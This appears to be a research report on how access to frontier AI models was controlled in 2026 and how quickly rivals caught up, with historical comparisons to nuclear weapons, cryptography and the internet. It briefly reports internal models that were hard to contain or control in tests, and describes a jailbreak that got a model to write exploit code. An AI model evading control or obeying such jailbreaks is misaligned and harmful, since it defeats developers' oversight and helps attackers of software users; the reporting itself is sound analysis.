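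Companies sometimes reveal that they have a stronger model without offering it to anyone. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The company said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

By late 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were questioning whether some models should ever be released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models at both companies that were far more capable than the public ones. The strongest had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep such models for internal use, offer outsiders narrower products, or stop training stronger ones. Anthropic responded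 that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Internal use would also leave the developer as the model's only user for as long as the developer chose. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how much stronger these models are.

### Glasswing and Daybreak

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model very good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, which makes it as useful to a criminal as to a security team. Anthropic gave it to a chosen group of organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access.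 The first outside users therefore included Google, which develops its own frontier models and is one of Anthropic's main competitors.

Anthropic alone set the terms. It offered up to $100 million in free use, and charged $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it returned. In early June it admitted about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic looked for organisations whose software would cause catastrophic damage if attackers got in. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

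OpenAI announced a similar programme, Daybreak, on May 11. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* lists Cloudflare, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Oracle among its partners. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were also in Glasswing, so a few large security companies had early access to both developers' best models.

Daybreak was less restrictive than Glasswing. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards, verified security workers could use it with fewer restrictions, and a small group could use a specialised version called GPT-5.5-Cyber. In June OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a test of security skills, against 81.8 per cent for ordinary GPT-5.5. The small group therefore had a model that was only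 slightly more skilled than the public one, at least on that test.

### The executive order of June 2

Until June 2026 the companies chose their own early users, although Anthropic had consulted the government. President Trump's order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials a role in choosing them. It directed several agencies to set up a process for this within 60 days.

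1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems.
2. The director of the NSA uses the tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can secure important systems.

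The 30 days run until the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as the wait before public release. The public gets the model after the partners, so it may have to wait longer. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft in May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14.

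The order also states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. It counts the 30 days back from a planned release, so it sets no date by which the government should see a model that a company intends to keep for itself. A developer can ask officials to assess a model still in development, but does not have to.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in a recent test Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known Windows flaw. Anthropic planned to give more vetted users access to Mythos 5 but had no clear timetable.

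Three days later the Commerce Department stopped both releases. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) describes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, placed the two models under export controls. No foreign government, company or individual, including foreigners living in the United States, could use them without permission. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the government was now limiting internal deployment as well.

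The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of American export controls of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. It objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models.

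The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers and a Glasswing partner. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Every model Anthropic tried could write the code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

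Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the result has some outside support. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those that other public models also pose. He told reporters that almost nobody in the security industry saw a factual basis for the ban (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). If they are right, the export controls kept Fable from its users, but people could still get the ability in question from other public models.

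Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. The Pentagon had labelled the company a national security risk after it raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued. There is no public evidence that the dispute caused the export controls, but it made people more likely to suspect that it had.

On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, so the version with fewer safeguards returned before the one meant for the public. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests for help with code more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most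 advanced models and their safeguards, so officials could test both.

### The first customers for GPT-5.6

On June 26, OpenAI offered its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, although it had planned to release the model to everyone. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had asked for this after seeing the company's plans. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

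Accounts differ on who picked the customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. O'Brien reported that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving them one by one. Quartz (2026) called the result a "government-curated access list" and noted that it went beyond the review in the June order. The order lets the government and the developer choose partners jointly, and does not mention the government asking a company to delay a public launch.

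The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. On July 8 the government cleared the model for a broad launch. The delay lasted less than two weeks, much shorter than the months OpenAI had chosen to wait with GPT-2 and GPT-4, but the important change was that the company now waited for officials to approve the launch.

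In a July 17 article, which the trade site ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), CNBC reported that the White House was going further. It quoted unnamed people who said companies would need explicit government approval for every partner they gave early access to. One of them said officials would make these decisions through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws. The June order had created the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, but gave it no power over access to models.

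A White House official denied the report, telling CNBC that testing was voluntary and that decisions about a release "rest entirely with the companies". That accurately describes the order, but it is hard to reconcile with what happened to Fable 5 three days after its release, or with OpenAI's explanation for delaying GPT-5.6.

### The unpublished framework

On August 1, officials finished the voluntary framework for testing models but did not publish it. Later that month, the White House showed it to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that smaller developers and those who release open-weight models were mostly left out. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right sent the White House a letter asking it to publish the framework. Two days after news of the letter broke, CBS News (2026) reported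 that the framework was still unpublished. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress had already called the administration's approach to AI "ad-hoc".

Companies were trying to become trusted partners so they could use the best models before their competitors. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described this status as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although the rules for getting it were unclear.

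The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, which companies had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Who should choose the first users

The main argument for restricting early access is that defenders need a head start, because attackers need only one flaw and a company may need weeks to fix each one it learns about. Simon Willison, an independent programmer who had no part in Glasswing, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary. He pointed out that Mythos had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and he expected other models to be able to do the same soon.

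Glasswing's results partly support this. By early June, its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic acknowledged that people could not check, report and fix flaws as fast as the model found them. A head start helps only if the fixes reach users before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within six to twelve months, and OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on one test less than four weeks after Anthropic published that forecast.

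A short list also leaves out most of the people who need protection. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced security tools, but about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June. Anthropic chose organisations that maintain software many others rely on, so their fixes protect far more than those 200. A local hospital with old software of its own benefits less. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, though, including covered models where appropriate.

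Critics of the government's role object mostly to the secrecy. The coalition that wrote to the White House argued that hiding the framework protects the largest developers, who have read it, from smaller ones who have not. This seems right, because a small developer cannot plan for a test whose pass mark is classified. The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to do well on them, but that reason does not apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners.

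Early access to Mythos gives the partners more than security, because it is a general-purpose model. A bank that gets it early to check its software also learns before its competitors what else the model can do. Companies had commercial reasons to favour large customers when they picked the partners, but officials who pick them in secret can favour political allies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes a hypothetical government that lets one party's national committee, but not the other's, use a new model before an election. The think tank opposes the administration, and nobody has shown that officials have done anything like this, though it would be hard to find out without a public list.

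The think tank also argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because the export controls on Anthropic were a warning to other developers. The order's promise not to create mandatory licensing does not remove that threat, because it applies only to the section on testing models, and the Commerce Department used separate powers over exports. The claim that the administration was punishing a company for refusing to cooperate is weaker, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before the release. Since Anthropic lost access to its market anyway, other developers could reasonably conclude that taking part does not protect them.

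Anthropic and the think tank both accept that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. They want Congress to write the rules, with published standards, and the think tank also wants a right to go to court. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill on AI, complained that officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

Some of the president's allies worried instead about overregulation. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, had blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming Washington about Mythos. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot announced a model called Kimi K3 that came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, Sacks warned that the United States could lose the AI race if it burdened itself with rules that other countries ignored. American export controls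 can keep foreigners from using Claude, but they do not stop a Chinese company from offering its own model worldwide.

### Who can use what in December 2026

The public can now use a newer version of the model that the government blocked in June. On November 9 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all its users and Mythos 5.2 to approved ones. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two again share an underlying model, and each costs about a third of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview in April. Organisations that want Mythos must apply through either a cybersecurity or a life sciences programme.

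| Who | What they can use |
|---|---|
| A developer's own staff | Everything the company has, including unreleased models |
| US government | Covered models, up to 30 days before trusted partners, if the developer agrees |
| Trusted partners | Covered models before the public, under rules that the government has not explained |
| Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research | Mythos 5.2, if Anthropic approves their application |
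| General public | Fable 5.2, with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology |
| Allied governments | Whatever developers and Washington allow; no published rule gives them early access |

Britain has had the best publicly known early access of any foreign government. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June release. But it did so by agreement with the company, and the export controls then applied to British officials as to anyone else. Conner could not say whether the secret framework lets such testing continue.

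Foreign companies in most countries can buy access to the public models. Some also got Mythos Preview through Glasswing. But when the government first let organisations use Mythos 5 again, on June 26, it approved only American ones, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners at the end of June. Chinese companies have the least access. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its services in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies.

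A foreign bank that relies on an American model could therefore lose it overnight, as every Fable customer did in June. The bank could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no government could switch it off from abroad, but it would have to accept whatever gap in quality remained.

### The three lags

These lags are for models with about the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, counted from April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced it.

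| Lag | Reading | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Rival lag | Less than three months | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 26 |
| Commercial lag | None | Anthropic is a private firm |
| Public lag, with safeguards | Nine weeks | Fable 5, June 9; offline from June 12 to July 1 |
| Public lag, without Anthropic's safeguards | Still running after eight months | Mythos 5.2 is open only to approved organisations |

The rival lag is based on OpenAI's report that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. One test cannot show that the two models were equal in everything. The starting date is also too late, because Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the company announced it, so the real public lags are longer than the table shows. The rival lag could be too long or too short, because OpenAI's staff also had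 Sol before June 26.

The last reading applies only to Anthropic's models. It would no longer hold if another developer released an equally capable open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves.

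## How far behind the leading AI developers their rivals are

Rivals usually match a leading AI model within months. On general tests, the top American firms are no more than about two months apart, and the best Chinese models are two to eight months behind them, depending on the test. China is much further behind in computing power. Huawei, its largest designer of AI chips, will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia.

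### Measuring a gap in days

Researchers measure how far behind a follower is by finding the first day on which a leader's public model scored at least as high as the follower's new model. The lag is the time from that day to the release of the follower's model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic had reached that level on September 1 with Claude Fable 5.1, so the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. By then Anthropic had raised the top score to 368.

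Both figures are correct. The first measures how long Moonshot took to catch up, and the second measures how out of date the best open-weight model is for someone using it now. The Next Web reported that Moonshot released the model on October 23, before publishing the weights. Counting to that date gives a third figure, 52 days, for how far behind Moonshot was as a competitor.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, combines the results of its tests using a method that psychologists developed for exams, with models in place of students. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and is 50 per cent when the two are equal. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its scale, each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) scored the Chinese model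 DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was two to eight months behind the leading developers' models, depending on who chose the tests. The figures below come from CAISI; *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis scores; and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose results the newsletter Import AI (2026) describes.

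| Tests | American models at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | Between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | About 5 to 8 months |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

DeepSeek decided which results to publish, whereas CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, DeepSeek V4 scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent.

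*How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The main reason for the difference is probably that developers can tune a model to a public test by training it on similar problems. The answers to public tests may also end up in the training data by accident, and private tests may cover skills that are harder to copy.

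A model can also be near the front in one skill and far behind in another. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 failed to turn any of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into an attack that could run any code the attacker wanted. The best American models succeeded with 20 of them on average.

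Unreleased models distort every one of these estimates. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, a rival that matched GPT-4 on the day of its release would have been seven months behind OpenAI, unless the rival had also held its model back. If the leaders now keep their best models internal for longer than the followers do, as employees' accounts from late 2026 suggest they might, the estimates are too low.

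### The top American firms

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index. The lags in this table are calculated from the index's scores for models released in spring 2026.

| Developer | Model | Released | Score | First public model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19 | 156.6 | Itself | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5 | 157.7 | Itself | None |
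| Meta | Muse Spark | April 8 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, February 5 | 2 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 156.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 weeks |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 5 months |

The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the American firms could easily be wrong. Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, was also stronger than the Anthropic model in the table. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) later compared it with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent to GPT-5.5's 41 at writing attacks on known flaws, but GPT-5.5 led by 71 to 66 on a set of hacking puzzles.

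This gap shows no clear sign of widening or narrowing, because the leading developer keeps changing. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put OpenAI three points ahead of both Google and Anthropic, but by December Anthropic was ahead.

Amazon is further behind. Anthropic had reached the same score as Amazon's Ergo model 175 days before Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres, so money and computers evidently do not guarantee that a developer will be close to the leaders.

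### China and the United States

In May, CAISI estimated that China was about eight months behind, based on DeepSeek V4. In July it found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was only weeks old. CAISI's private software test did not support this, since GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61.

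Kimi K3 came out that month, and Axios reported that it undermined the American belief that China was six to twelve months behind. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and its successor was 64 days behind in November. CAISI's figures and Raschka's are not comparable, but both fell during 2026.

Some analysts compare scores instead of dates. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Such percentages shrink when tests become too easy for all the models. On CAISI's three maths tests, DeepSeek V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 between 96 and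 100, so these tests barely measure how far apart the two models are.

By late November some commentators expected the gap to grow again because of new American restrictions on chips and distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months. Chinese models released so far provide little evidence of the restrictions' effects.

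### Open-weight and closed models

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the open-weight gap overlaps with the previous one. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were three months behind on average, and raised this to four months for the period since January 2026. Other tests show longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they can handle, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by UK AISI and Barry, compared them on hacking.

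| What was tested | Published | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking (UK AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Judging furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |

UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so on its tests open-weight models have been catching up. Progress on general ability is less steady. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and was only two to three and a half months by mid-2026. But the first model on Raschka's list, Meta's Llama 3.1, was 71 days behind in July 2024, almost the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro more than two years later. The gap seems to rise and fall with individual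 releases, so a writer can show almost any trend by choosing which ones to compare.

### How followers catch up

Rivals can catch up most easily by using published research. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the method secret. DeepSeek matched it 130 days later with a model called R1. It helped DeepSeek to know that such a model was possible, as it had helped later developers of the atomic bomb. DeepSeek then published R1's weights and an account of its training, which other developers could copy.

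Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers. In the summer of 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. In April 2026 its Muse Spark model was two months behind the best public models. Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres, so the new researchers were not the only reason it was that close.

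Theft is harder to measure. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. Stealing a model's weights would help a rival much more, because the rival would have the finished model and need only computers to run it. Soviet spies, by contrast, brought home instructions for a bomb that still took years to build.

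The computing needed to reach a given level of performance also falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about a ninth to a twelfth of the computing that OpenAI had used for GPT-5, released five and a half months earlier. The two models' scores were less than two points apart. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even if it were far off, Kimi K2.5 would still have needed much less computing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year or less.

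### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, The Decoder reported. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans that month, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). On September 8 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web. Reuters quoted an American official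 who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

The public evidence does not show how much distillation helped. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. American models refuse many requests for working attacks, so a company copying their answers would collect few good examples. But a company that had put less effort into hacking would get the same result. The newsletter Interconnects attributes Kimi K3 to competent work in familiar areas such as data, algorithms and model design, done with far fewer resources than the American firms have.

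Distillation is better for catching up than for getting ahead, because the copied answers reflect only what the stronger model can already do. It also requires access to the stronger model, so a developer can prevent rivals from copying its best model by keeping it for its own staff. This gives the leaders another reason to deploy models internally.

### Chips, money and secrecy

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip this year has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

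Export controls cause much of this. Huawei's manufacturer cannot buy the machines that print the densest circuits, and China probably won't have its own until after 2030. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it cannot meet demand in China (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

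Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing capacity from satellite pictures. They counted the rooftop cooling units to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips the buildings held. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

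Chinese companies have got around the controls by smuggling Nvidia chips and by renting them in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that computers rented abroad give China computing power equivalent to a million H100s this year, about twelve times Horinger's capacity. In November the American government and AI companies acted against smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation at the same time, according to the technology commentator Parekh (2026).

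The government could also undo much of the effect itself. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a better chip than the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

Chinese developers have much less money too. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, while OpenAI's was about $13 billion. But investors valued Z.ai at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and at $65 billion in July, so it can now raise far more.

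DeepSeek's 130-day lag suggests that secrecy slows followers less than it once slowed users of cryptography. Even so, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training method, and rivals have to rediscover such details at their own expense. Leaders also learn from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead by training directly on users' feedback, which is harder for a company whose users run the model on their own machines.

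### Matching a model and running millions of copies

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but that the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power. By CAISI's measure, Chinese models did not catch up that soon. The United States has kept its computing advantage, which matters more than the gap between models for anything that requires a lot of AI work at once.

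If one copy of a model needs as much computing power as 20 H100s, Horinger could run about 4,000 copies and Colossus 2, in Tennessee, about 57,000. With equally good models, Colossus 2 could serve 14 times as many customers or run 14 times as many experiments. Cheaper models can narrow this gap. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost up to 53 per cent less to run than a comparable American model on some tests, though up to 41 per cent more on others. Halving the cost would double the number of copies Horinger could run, but Colossus 2 could still run seven times as many.

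Export controls have therefore limited how much AI China can run more than how good its best model is. This helps American firms and probably the American economy, but it offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker may need only one copy of a model. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated break-in to a company network with nobody defending it. The same task would take a human expert about 20 hours. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, another open-weight Chinese model, to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

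## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Governments had first access to all five older technologies, apart from a few uses such as live satellite communications. Private companies had first access to frontier AI. Rivals caught up within about seven years in every case, but the public waited between nine weeks and several decades for access, and still has no access to nuclear weapons.

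| Technology | First holder | Who paid | Rival lag | Commercial lag | Public lag | What ended the lead | Who has gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | US Army | US government | 4 years | Still running | Still running | The Soviet test | The nine states that have them |
| Electronic computers | British codebreakers | British government | About 7 years | Just under 8 years | About 31 years | Machines built from published American designs | American companies |
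| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ | British government | Nearly 3½ years | About 16 years | About 17½ years | Academics who found it again and published it | Internet companies and their users |
| Satellite photography | US intelligence | US government | 20 months | 12 years | 12 years; 36 for sharp pictures | Soviet satellites, then foreign sellers | US government |
| Internet | The Pentagon and its researchers | US government | 2 to 4 years | About 21½ years | 20 years | The government's decision to hand it over | American companies founded later |
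| Frontier AI | Anthropic | Private investors | Under 3 months | None | 9 weeks, with safeguards | OpenAI's next model | Too early to say |

The satellite row covers photography because the Soviet Union launched the first satellite of any kind. The AI row covers models about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. The last column is a matter of judgement.

### When governments came first

Governments mostly came first where nobody else would pay for the expensive step. Only a state wanted an atomic bomb, photographs of Soviet airfields or a machine for reading German army messages. AT&T could have built a packet network but saw little demand for one. It did pay for Telstar, because it already had customers who would pay for calls across the Atlantic. Frontier AI developers could likewise hope for millions of customers, so investors paid for the training and no government had to.

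Public-key cryptography doesn't fit this pattern. GCHQ invented it around the time a bank asked IBM for a cipher, so private buyers for encryption already existed. GCHQ was probably first because it employed people to work on problems with encryption keys.

The period may explain why states came first as much as the lack of buyers does. Governments paid for all five technologies during the Second World War or the Cold War, when they were spending heavily on work that might help against an enemy. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether a state would also come first in a calmer time.

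### How quickly rivals followed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* looks at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The gaps in this table are his, and the last column comes from his dates for other countries.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
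| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

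Bostrom concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. The six gaps average about 26 months, but three were four months or less and the other three were at least three years. The short gaps all involved rockets that both countries were already building when one of them succeeded, whereas the Soviet bomb programme became large only after Hiroshima. A gap therefore depends partly on when the follower started. Several AI companies have been training frontier models at the same time, so the gaps between them are likely to be short.

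Some of the figures also depend on what counts as success. The one-month gap in human spaceflight is between Yuri Gagarin's flight and Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight, which did not reach orbit. An American first orbited the Earth ten months after Gagarin. Bostrom counts intercontinental missiles once they are in service. If he had counted tests instead, the Soviets would have won the missile race, because the rocket that launched Sputnik was an intercontinental missile.

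Third countries took much longer than the first rival. They acquired the technology five to nine years after the leader in five of the races, and 42 years after in human spaceflight. Britain bought its 1968 missiles from the United States. So even when one rival catches up quickly, two countries can remain the only ones with a technology for a long time. AI may be similar, since the strongest models are American and the closest followers are Chinese.

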